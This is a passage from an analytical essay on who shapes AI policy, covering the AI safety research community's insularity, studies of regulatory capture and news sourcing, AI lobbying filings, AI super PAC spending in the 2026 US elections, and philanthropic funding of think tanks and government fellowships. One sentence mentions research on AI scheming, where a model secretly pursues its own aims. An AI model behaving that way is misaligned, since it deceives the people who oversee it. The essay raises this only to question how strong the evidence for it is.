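The study is weaker on influence over policy. Having people in policy organisations does not show that they changed a law, and the researchers did not set out to trace individual decisions. Later writers have sometimes claimed such influence anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and her colleagues when it describes a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. The researchers also chose not to examine the rival AI ethics community, which concentrates on present harms such as discrimination, so they can't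 say whether safety researchers are more closed than other specialists.

Their article appeared in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a 2024 special issue of the online journal First Monday. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers other venues had turned down or found awkward, and that contributors reviewed one another's work. Earlier reviewers had often complained that the papers were too negative about computer scientists or generalised too much. Metcalf saw this as pressure not to name power. He may be right, but reviewers who share an author's premises are less likely to notice an overgeneralisation.

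Another contributor, Émile Torres, argued in the same conversation that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of the movement that produced AI safety research, and that the profit motive explains only part of what they do. If so, a safety institute and a frontier lab may agree because they share intellectual origins. An official who heard the same warning from both could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation, though their shared origins do not make the warning false.

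### Is the community closed?

In *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024), Kevin Frazier, a law professor who directs a centre on AI risk, replied to the charge that the community is insular. He pointed out that it is international and includes computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and people who build AI for a living. Some members would lose money under strict regulation. He thought this made the community hard to dismiss as exclusive or self-interested.

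Frazier's community looks diverse largely because he defines it so broadly, though. He includes people who have raised similar doubts but never called themselves members. The core that Ahmed and her colleagues described could still be narrow.

Writing in May 2024, he also questioned whether the community had achieved much. An open letter calling for a pause in AI development had attracted headlines, he wrote, but "ultimately did nothing to slow AI's momentum". Since then, California has passed SB 53 and the White House has issued its June 2026 order, both of which contain ideas that safety researchers had long promoted. The researchers may have influenced these measures, but Mythos had also given officials a direct reason to act.

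Haas's theory requires members of an epistemic community to share beliefs about causes as well as a general concern. Safety experts only partly meet this condition. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 of them, found that many held the traditional view that the main threat is an AI with the wrong goals taking control. But the interviewer found more opposition to such standard views than expected, and the field was more divided on many important questions than outsiders might suppose. Experts who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen can still agree that catastrophe is the subject officials should discuss.

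That agreement excludes other researchers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition under which any project that aims to reduce harm from AI counts as safety research. Work on biased hiring software would qualify. They find that people in the field tend to describe AI safety more narrowly, in terms of catastrophic risks from future systems. An official who invites "AI safety experts" to a meeting may therefore get only specialists in catastrophic risks without intending to.

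Publication records also suggest a split between AI safety and AI ethics research. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed a network of more than 6,000 papers and found high homophily, meaning that researchers mostly connect with others in their own field, and fragile links between the two fields. This result doesn't indicate that either field is more insular than the other.

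Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is a detailed critique from within the safety world. It discloses that Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known funder, is also Transformer's main funder. It describes researchers who train, get funding and publish within a small network in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where colleagues are often also friends or partners. Many post their findings on LessWrong, a web forum. A more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, admits people only after they have earned the trust of existing members, even if they work on the subject professionally.

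David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues. They replied that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy.

Transformer gives examples of the harm this may do. Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a model do, keep reinventing existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in that subject "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with research on ape language some fifty years earlier.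 They warned that in both cases a tight-knit group with strong expectations may read too much into what it observes. They wanted better evidence because they took the risk of scheming seriously.

There are also good reasons for the closed network. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he likened to three years in other fields. Peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. Safety researchers also share much of their work for free and discuss it in detail. Their isolation was only partly their choice, since most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently, according to Krueger.

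The field is growing quickly. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. If these newcomers all learn from the same mentors and rely on the same tests, the field gains fewer independent judgments than it gains researchers, as in the earlier calculation about advisers.

Some of the community's sympathisers think it has suffered politically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that a technical group focused on human extinction raised the alarm before anyone had built a broad coalition that could turn public anxiety into political action. One reader of Transformer added that the field communicates badly even when it tries to reach outsiders, because it offers raw technical papers and calculations about billions of future lives. A movement with little public support can still have strong influence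 among officials, since a regulator writing a test needs only a handful of specialists.

### Capture in a hundred news articles

Birhane and colleagues attempted something more systematic than interviews. A group of seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. Drawing on those discussions and on research into tobacco, oil and other industries, the team produced a list of 27 mechanisms that enable capture, in five categories:

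| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings, political contributions |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | Revolving door, officials who own a stake in a company |
| Market influence | 4 | Standards set by industry groups, threats to competitors |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring laws, misreading them, retaliating against whistleblowers |
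| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hyping technology, playing down harms |

The team then applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 at random from 100 reports that the experts had collected in a private discussion forum. The other 75 came from Reuters and covered three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. A search had returned more than 24,000 results, which the team narrowed by source, headline words and relevance before sampling.

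The study recorded 249 instances of capture mechanisms, 79 in the experts' articles and 170 in the Reuters articles. The most common categories were "epistemic and discourse influence" and "elusion of law". The second consisted largely of alleged breaches or strained readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The Reuters articles averaged about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in early 2025. Eleven of them contained none.

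The researchers also found arguments justifying industry's position in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Warnings about the national interest, such as falling behind in a race, came third, and appeals to competitiveness appeared in 12. These counts are direct evidence that market logic is prominent in news about AI rules, but they are little evidence of how persuasive officials found the arguments.

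Two members of the team labelled each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. Exact matches are hard to reach when there are 27 labels and an article can have several, but complete disagreement on more than a third of the articles means that the categories leave a lot to judgment. For example, one annotator read a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a German defence firm as economic coercion of a government, and the other did not. The team settled such cases by discussion and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, so another team might well arrive at different final figures.

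The results also depend heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appears in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection and 3 percent of those from Reuters. The revolving door appears in 24 and 5 percent, respectively. The experts' higher figures are unsurprising because they had deliberately collected reports about regulation and capture. Lobbying could be common and still rarely appear in the Reuters articles, because a news agency covering a summit has little reason to report who met whom beforehand. The headline filter for the Reuters articles also looked for company names and the word "antitrust", which would tend to bring in stories about companies in legal trouble. That may partly explain why elusion of law ranked so high.

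A deeper difficulty is deciding what counts as a mechanism. One label applies when a government repeats the industry's framing or considers only the industry's position. But a minister who says that red tape is holding back growth may have been lobbied into that opinion or may have held it for decades, so the speech is consistent with both capture and state dominance. Breaking copyright law may be a serious wrong without being a way of influencing the people who write the rules.

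Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs, and that their results do not address whether the mechanisms caused any regulatory outcome. A statement in the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likewise says that the team cannot establish a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless urge policymakers to treat the industry's influence as an emergency. The 249 instances can't support that conclusion by themselves, and it depends more on the other investigations they review. Later researchers can still use the list of mechanisms to decide what to look for in meeting records and drafts.

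### Who gets quoted

Counting sources in news stories requires less interpretation. The Reuters Institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60 percent of the articles centred on industry products or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. A third of the individual sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities. The institute's 2019 follow-up, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, found that academics made up about 17 percent of sources in AI news.

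A more recent count found a larger imbalance. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) analysed a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67 percent worked in the commercial technology industry. The remaining third came from government, universities, civil society and elsewhere. Civil society organisations accounted for 3.5 percent of the people mentioned. Tanner and Bryden (2023), cited by Birhane and colleagues, looked at 1,000 articles and found no civil society representatives or organisations among the 25 people or organisations journalists quoted most.

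Barakat also found that the newspaper called people from the industry "AI experts", while one article called a professor at the University of California, Berkeley an "outside expert". Reporters often cast academics and campaigners as sceptics, regardless of what they said. This resembles what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, though the wording alone doesn't prove prejudice.

Part of the imbalance arises because reporters naturally quote a company when it launches a product. A fairer test of whose judgment journalists trust would count only stories about regulation or social effects, where a company has no special claim to speak first. Reporters also face practical obstacles to balanced coverage. *From Hype to Reality* (Fermiano and Goerg, 2025), which surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries and interviewed 12 specialists, lists among them corporate secrecy, economic pressure, and limited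 access to independent experts for lack of knowledge or money. The journalists had volunteered for the survey and only half had ever written about AI, so it is a weak guide to the profession as a whole.

Academics can also lead a national debate about AI, ahead of industry. In Sweden, *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) found that academics had written 31 of 74 articles about AI, more than people from industry, politics or campaign groups. The study counted authors, not quotations, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of the other studies. A few individuals can still matter a great deal within such a group. One person wrote all four of the articles by mathematicians, and only a few academics raised long-term risk.

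Journalists can quote a company without praising it. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research on leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, which found their treatment of AI more critical than earlier work had assumed. Some of the policy experts Wei interviewed also described parts of the press as strongly hostile to technology companies.

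Coverage is concentrated within the industry as well. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-monitoring company Carma, examines 12,000 articles published in 37 markets in 2025. OpenAI received 22 percent of the coverage of AI companies and Anthropic 4 percent. Yet Anthropic's announcement about Mythos led to an executive order a few months later. Officials responded to what the company knew about its own model, and its press coverage the year before was a poor guide to that knowledge.

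### Who answers consultations and who gets invited

Journalists choose whom to quote, and officials choose whom to invite, but anyone may answer an open consultation. Tran and colleagues found little sign that companies overwhelmed open consultations with evidence. At Senator Schumer's closed summit, however, most attendees were technology chief executives. An expert in Wei and colleagues' study recalled that Schumer's top aide had moved to Microsoft, which then became the only company with two representatives at the summit.

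A single summit can't establish a pattern for Congress, but the contrast suggests that a company's advantage should be greatest where organizers choose who attends and smallest where participation is open. Open participation may still achieve little if officials have already settled the main questions. A European think tank executive told Wei that the most important stage comes before any draft exists, when powerful companies may be more involved than others.

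Counts of witnesses also don't measure how useful or self-interested the testimony was, which the former congressional staffer illustrated with a hearing on cryptocurrency. An exchange had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime, and they spoke on its behalf. They gave Congress helpful information that few others had, mixed with points that suited their employer. A tally would list them as industry witnesses. To work out how much they helped or hurt the hearing, Congress would need its own experts to check each thing they said.

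## Lobbying and election spending

Unlike witnesses at a hearing, lobbyists mostly talk to officials in private. American law requires lobbying firms, and organisations with their own lobbyists, to file quarterly reports. Each report lists the client, the lobbyists, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. It also gives a broad subject, such as taxes or defence, and a total sum for the quarter. Filers don't have to name the officials, state the client's position or divide the sum between subjects. Employees who spend less than a fifth of their time lobbying are exempt from registering.

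Lobbyists give congressional staff policy briefs, suggest changes to technical definitions and sometimes draft bills, as the newsletter writer cainhillier explains in *Capitol Hill Climbing*. They also tell their clients which members of Congress are sympathetic. Much of this work is what capture theorists call information capture, though a brief can be both self-interested and correct.

### Who hires AI lobbyists

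Filers who mention AI do so in a text box because it is not one of the official subjects. In *Generative Influence*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched filings from 2020 to 2025 for artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles and data centres. They counted everyone who reported lobbying on any of these at least once in a year. Because many lobbyists have several clients, Tanglis and O'Grady also counted lobbyist-client pairs, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times.

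| | 2022 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 | 168% |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% | |
| Clients | 304 | 1,024 | 237% |
| Lobbyist-client pairings | 1,672 | 6,110 | 265% |
| Pairings per client | 5.5 | 6.0 | 8% |

The last row, pairings divided by clients, shows that the average client's team barely grew. Nearly all of the increase came from the arrival of about 700 more organisations.

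Companies and their trade groups account for 5,016 of the 2025 pairings, or 82 percent. The rest involve unions, universities, advocacy groups and other non-corporate clients. The 30 clients with the most AI lobbyists are all corporate, as are 91 of the top 100.

AI lobbying is spread across many clients, however. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 AI lobbyists, Microsoft 63, Meta 55, Intuit 51 and Amazon 48 (tied with Adobe). The top five account for 308 lobbyist-client pairings, about 5 percent of the total. Tanglis and O'Grady list the 31 largest clients, which make up only about 20 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on that list, where the smallest entry is 28 lobbyists, so neither lab had more AI lobbyists than Walmart.

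Trade groups make the field look more scattered than it is, because a company can lobby through an association as well as in its own name. The Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired lobbyists to approach the White House in 2025. But corporate clients often want different things. The table also includes Netflix, a hospital association and the drug makers' association, and a rule that made businesses liable for the AI models they use would suit a lab but could hurt a hospital. Stigler expected organised customers to resist an industry, and judging by the lobbying figures, AI companies' customers seem well able to do so.

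According to the table's notes, the lobbyists work on many subjects, so Microsoft's 63 did not all spend their time on AI. The report attributes 30 percent of "total AI lobbyists" to software companies, but that percentage refers to corporate pairings only. Software companies' 1,448 pairings make up 29 percent of corporate pairings and 24 percent of all pairings. Neither percentage covers the whole technology industry, because Google and Meta are classified under media and entertainment.

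A keyword search also misses some lobbying. Tanglis and O'Grady point out that a filer who wrote "energy infrastructure" may have been lobbying for data centres. Data centre companies also try to influence the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission through its consultations with interested parties, which lobbying filings don't cover. A former chairman of the commission now has a consulting firm that represents the Data Center Coalition in similar consultations at PJM Interconnection. The commission oversees PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 states and Washington, DC.

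Tanglis and O'Grady's counts cannot support their conclusion that the surge in lobbying "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". Congress had not regulated AI in 2022 either, when there were far fewer lobbyists, and Tanglis and O'Grady don't examine what lobbyists asked for or which bills failed as a result.

### The labs' own spending

Although the leading labs had small lobbying teams in 2025, their spending is rising quickly. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, adds up the lobbying filings of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. The three companies spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly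 half of it in 2026.

These sums cover everything the companies lobbied on. They are also still modest for the technology industry. According to cainhillier, eight of its largest firms, including OpenAI, spent $71 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

The increase came as the companies faced more threats. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. The American Action Forum, a policy institute whose list POGO cites, classifies about half of them as attempts to reduce harm. A company that expects to lose has a strong reason to lobby harder, so high spending may reflect weakness as well as power.

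### Registers in Europe and Canada

Organisations that lobby the European Union's institutions declare their annual lobbying costs in a public transparency register. These declarations help little when participants in policymaking conceal whom they represent. Black and colleagues cite an investigation of workshops on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 848 of about 4,000 participants had not disclosed ties to large technology companies. The 848 included law firms, trade associations and think tanks. Such hidden ties could also distort studies that sort commenters in open consultations by the kind of organisation they appear to be, such as the one by Tran and colleagues.

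Canada requires less disclosure than the EU or the United States. Its registry records contacts between lobbyists and officials, but companies don't have to report what they spend, so nobody could produce a Canadian version of POGO's figures from official records. Black and colleagues instead examined four cases: a failed AI bill, laws on online streaming and news, a bill on online harms, and trade agreements.

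Companies described their lobbying in very general terms in Canada's lobbying registry. LinkedIn's consultants described one subject as "online harms, protection of minors and their data online". Salesforce combined trade, government purchasing, law enforcement and access to information. A reader could not tell from either entry whether the company wanted the online harms bill to pass. The registry did show that most of Google's in-house lobbyists in Canada had previously worked for the Canadian government.

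Companies can also apply pressure that lobbying registers don't cover. When Canada required large platforms to pay news publishers, Google negotiated a cap of 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta refused to bargain and blocked news for its 11 million Canadian users. Withdrawing a service from millions of voters puts much more pressure on a government than meeting with an official does, but it isn't lobbying under Canadian law.

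The AI bill is a more ambiguous case. Technology companies lobbied for voluntary and flexible rules, while privacy groups objected that the process favoured industry. The bill did not pass, so the companies got neither the flexible law they wanted nor a strict one. Black and colleagues attribute the failure partly to public distrust of an industry-centred process, which is plausible. Four cases in which companies tried hard to influence policy can't show how often such efforts succeed.

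### How super PACs work

An ordinary political action committee (PAC) in the United States may give a candidate at most $5,000 per election. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as it gives them no money and does not coordinate with them. Two court decisions in 2010 made super PACs possible.

Super PACs must disclose their donors, but they can take money from non-profits that don't have to disclose theirs. Donors can also give through companies. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the largest AI network, Leading the Future, routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

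The super PAC Leading the Future began in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm also hired 42 AI lobbyists in 2025, nearly as many as Google.

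Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards, started some months later to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), The Intercept's analysis of election filings. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) puts Anthropic's own donations to the network at more than $40 million. Each network has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

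Some critics regard both networks as industry lobbies. Gallagher quotes the technology writer Molly White, who calls Public First's work "self-serving lobbying framed as principled advocacy". Anthropic could gain from rules that it can meet more easily than its competitors can. But Andreessen and Brockman also have large stakes in AI and want the opposite rules, so a financial interest in AI does not by itself determine which policy a donor supports. Public First's spending disproves a campaigner's claim, quoted by POGO, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", although much of the money for regulation also came from an AI company.

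### What the totals count

Reports on the 2026 elections give very different totals because they count money at different stages. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. By mid-August AI-focused PACs had raised $107 million and spent $55.5 million on federal races, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). By election day they had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026). A widely quoted figure of $250 million includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs, which spent more than twice as much as the AI-focused PACs.

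These figures overlap. White warns readers of *Tech Influence Watch*, a public tracker of the two industries' political money, not to add up donations, PAC funds and spending, because they are the same money at different stages.

Campaign Legal Center describes the $180 million as an effort to elect sympathetic candidates, but some of it may have had other uses. The centre counts Anthropic among the donors, and Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections. The condition may make little difference, because if the gift pays for policy advertisements, the network can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

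Outside a single Democratic primary, AI money supported the two parties roughly equally, according to White's figures. Overall, $50.2 million was spent benefiting Democrats and $28.8 million benefiting Republicans, but more than $20 million went into that primary, where it was bound to help a Democrat.

### Where AI companies' money met

That primary was held in June in New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a law regulating AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's slightly lower count of their combined spending, $21.3 million, is 42 percent of what the two networks spent on primaries.

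Bores lost to Micah Lasher. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may have helped defeat a prominent supporter of regulation, but the candidate who beat him wasn't an opponent of it. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had raised the profile of AI as an issue.

The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI policy. Leading the Future attacked Bores for having worked at the data company Palantir, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors. Voters learned nothing about the RAISE Act from such advertisements, so their votes are poor evidence of their views on it.

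AI groups spent much less on the general election of 3 November. The table lists some of the closely watched races, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that favours data centres | Graham lost |
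| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat). Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
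| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |

Two smaller groups appear in the table. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, paid for an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians would regulate it for their own benefit. For South Carolina, White counts nearly $4.1 million, which is less than Sataua's figure.

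Leading the Future and Public First supported opposing sides in New York and Florida, and in both places the network that spent more lost. Two races are far too few to show that money doesn't help, and a network may spend more because its candidate is in trouble.

The national result also explains most of the losses better than anything the AI groups did. Gil (2026) notes in *AI and Crypto's Election Spending Spree Backfired Spectacularly* that Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Both Leading the Future and Public First supported Republicans who lost, but the losses alone don't show whether the money helped or hurt those candidates.

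The money may have hurt some candidates. Annie Andrews, who ran against Graham in South Carolina, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why spending is weak evidence of influence

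Super PACs often publish the share of their candidates who won. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC network on which Leading the Future's organisers modelled their own, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. If they had lost every competitive race, Fairshake's success rate would still have been 80 percent.

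Leading the Future also spent mainly on safe seats in the general election. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races. As of 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. These choices suggest that changing who sat in Congress was not the network's main goal.

Spending on a sure winner makes more sense as a way to gain or keep a politician's goodwill. White gives the example of three Democrats in safe or likely seats who voted for the crypto industry's main bills. Crypto groups then spent about $1 million supporting each of them. That money can't have directly caused the earlier votes, though the members may have expected a reward. They may also have agreed with the industry from the start, just as academics funded by companies may already have agreed with their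 funders.

To find out whether the money changes votes, a researcher would have to compare politicians who received it with similar ones who didn't, and know how each had voted or spoken beforehand. Lobbying filings make this difficult because they don't record what the client asked for. Election filings are more useful because they list the candidate and the amount, but they can't show what a member of Congress would have done without the spending.

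Super PACs can also influence candidates without spending money on their races. Gallagher cites a Politico report that Democratic consultants had advised candidates in competitive seats to keep quiet about AI in case the super PACs attacked them. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often candidates mentioned AI before and after Leading the Future's attack on Bores. They would need to separate competitive seats from safe ones, because candidates in safe seats had less to fear. The threat may be weaker after November, when Sherrod Brown, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry, won his race to return to the Senate even though Fairshake's affiliates and allies spent $64 million to stop him.

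## Who funds and staffs the think tanks and government AI bodies

Members of Congress and federal agencies need people who can explain AI to them. Think tanks and fellowship programmes supply many of these people, usually with donors' money. Grant databases and tax filings list many of the donors and amounts, so this funding is easier to study than lobbying.

### The money behind the think tanks

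The best-known donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, launched it in 2011. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that their fortune has supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. Only part of that sum went to AI, because it also funds work on global health and animal welfare. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026), by its chief executive, reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the couple's foundation. Good Ventures therefore supplied roughly four-fifths of the 2025 total.

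Berger told Smith that philanthropy can build technical expertise before governments are ready to regulate, and that regulators could later hire the people it has supported. He added that government AI institutes have struggled to keep their staff. Philanthropic support is a reasonable way to fix a shortage of experts, but it also gives a private funder a say in who will be qualified for public jobs.

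Open Philanthropy first gave RAND, the think tank where Kevin Wei was a fellow, $5.5 million to spend at the discretion of its chief executive, Jason Matheny. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023. Three later entries in the same database add $2.5 million (*Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*), $6 million (*Technology and Security Policy Center*) and $2.5 million (*Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*). Matheny spent the money on training in technology policy, a China research centre and a fund for research that policymakers could use, among other things. A discretionary gift leaves the funder little control over individual projects, so the funder has to trust one person's judgment. Open Philanthropy said Matheny's earlier work had impressed it.

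Most of the reporting on the other American groups comes from conservative outlets that are suspicious of them. The *Washington Examiner* has investigated two. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) covers the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covers the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places specialists in government. *AI Claims Political Neutrality* (Lucas, 2026) looks at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. The table also includes tax data from Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* and a grant that Open Philanthropy lists for GovAI, the British institute whose staff helped write *Trust but Verify*.

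| Institution | Documented funding | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | At least $27 million from Open Philanthropy, 2023 to 2025 | Research and training for policymakers |
| CSET | $97 million from Open Philanthropy, 2019 to 2021 | Policy analysis, and staff on loan to the White House |
| Horizon | $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy to start, $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, $10.9 million through two donor-advised funds in 2024 | Fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks |
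| Foundation for American Innovation | $1.7 million from the Packard Foundation, $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, $350,000 from the Hewlett Foundation, over $300,000 a year each from the Bradley and Scaife foundations | Policy research |
| GovAI (UK) | $2.5 million from Open Philanthropy for "field building" | Policy research |

Judging how much each group depends on this money requires knowing its total income. CSET relied on Open Philanthropy for almost all its money in those years. RAND gets more than half of its funding from the US government, according to Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), a critical article by an advocacy group. RAND could survive losing every gift in the table, though its AI programmes might not. RAND also has other donors who worry about catastrophic risk. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center*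 lists about $1 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in 2025.

Tax filings don't always show who funds an organization. Someone who gives through a donor-advised fund hands the money to a sponsoring charity and later recommends who should receive it, and the filing names only the charity. The two largest grants to Horizon in 2024 came this way, so the filing doesn't show whether Horizon had found new supporters or still relied on the old ones.

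The Foundation for American Innovation has the most varied funders in the table. Its president, Zach Graves, told Lucas that no single funder provides more than 10 percent of its revenue, and that its work shapes funders' thinking about AI, "not the other way around". If the whole Packard grant had counted towards one year, the foundation would have needed at least $17 million in revenue to stay within that limit, or less if the grant was spread over several years. A group that takes money from both conservative and liberal foundations can keep operating if it loses one of them.

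### From a grant to a congressional office

Open Philanthropy initially ran its own policy fellowship, with six- or twelve-month placements due to begin in 2022. According to its grant list, it also gave Georgetown about $486,000 for policy fellowships in 2021 and 2022. Horizon, a separate organisation, now does similar work. It chooses applicants, trains them, helps them find a host office and pays for one or two years of full-time work, according to a notice for its 2027 cohort posted by Rutgers University.

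The host decides what the fellow works on. One fellow went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, where Horizon's profile says she spent time "supporting export controls", the limits on selling advanced chips to China. Another, a data scientist, went to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers those controls. He studied whether the controls could reduce risks from combining AI with biology. The Washington Examiner found that both then received offers to stay in government. Many other fellows get full-time offers from their host office or elsewhere in government.

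A fellow in Congress can research a subject, brief the member and help draft a letter or a bill, but can't introduce the bill or vote on it. A fellow at an agency can't issue a rule. The member may ignore the fellow's advice, but an office that takes on a fellow because it lacks technical staff may have nobody else who can check the fellow's work. Fellows have the most influence over technical details and over which problems reach the member. Agenda-setting and information capture concern this kind of influence.

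Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow while his office and Senator Elizabeth Warren's wrote letters together about the chipmaker Nvidia and China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before foreign ones, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. His office did not answer the Examiner's question about whether the fellow had helped to shape it. The fellow may have brought him the idea, or Banks may just as easily have already been worried about China and wanted a fellow who could help him act on it. Drafts of the bill and Banks's statements from before the fellow arrived could show whether the idea came before the fellow.

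Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions, that it doesn't screen applicants for ideology and that its fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". In Congress, nine fellows went to Republican offices and six to Democratic ones, which supports Horizon's claim to be bipartisan. Some fellows have published essays that criticise apocalyptic arguments about AI. People who share the funder's concerns may still be more likely to apply. An effective altruism website, whose readers are more likely than most to share those concerns, lists the programme under "global catastrophic risks" (*2026 Horizon Fellowship*). The Rutgers notice shows that Horizon also recruits elsewhere.

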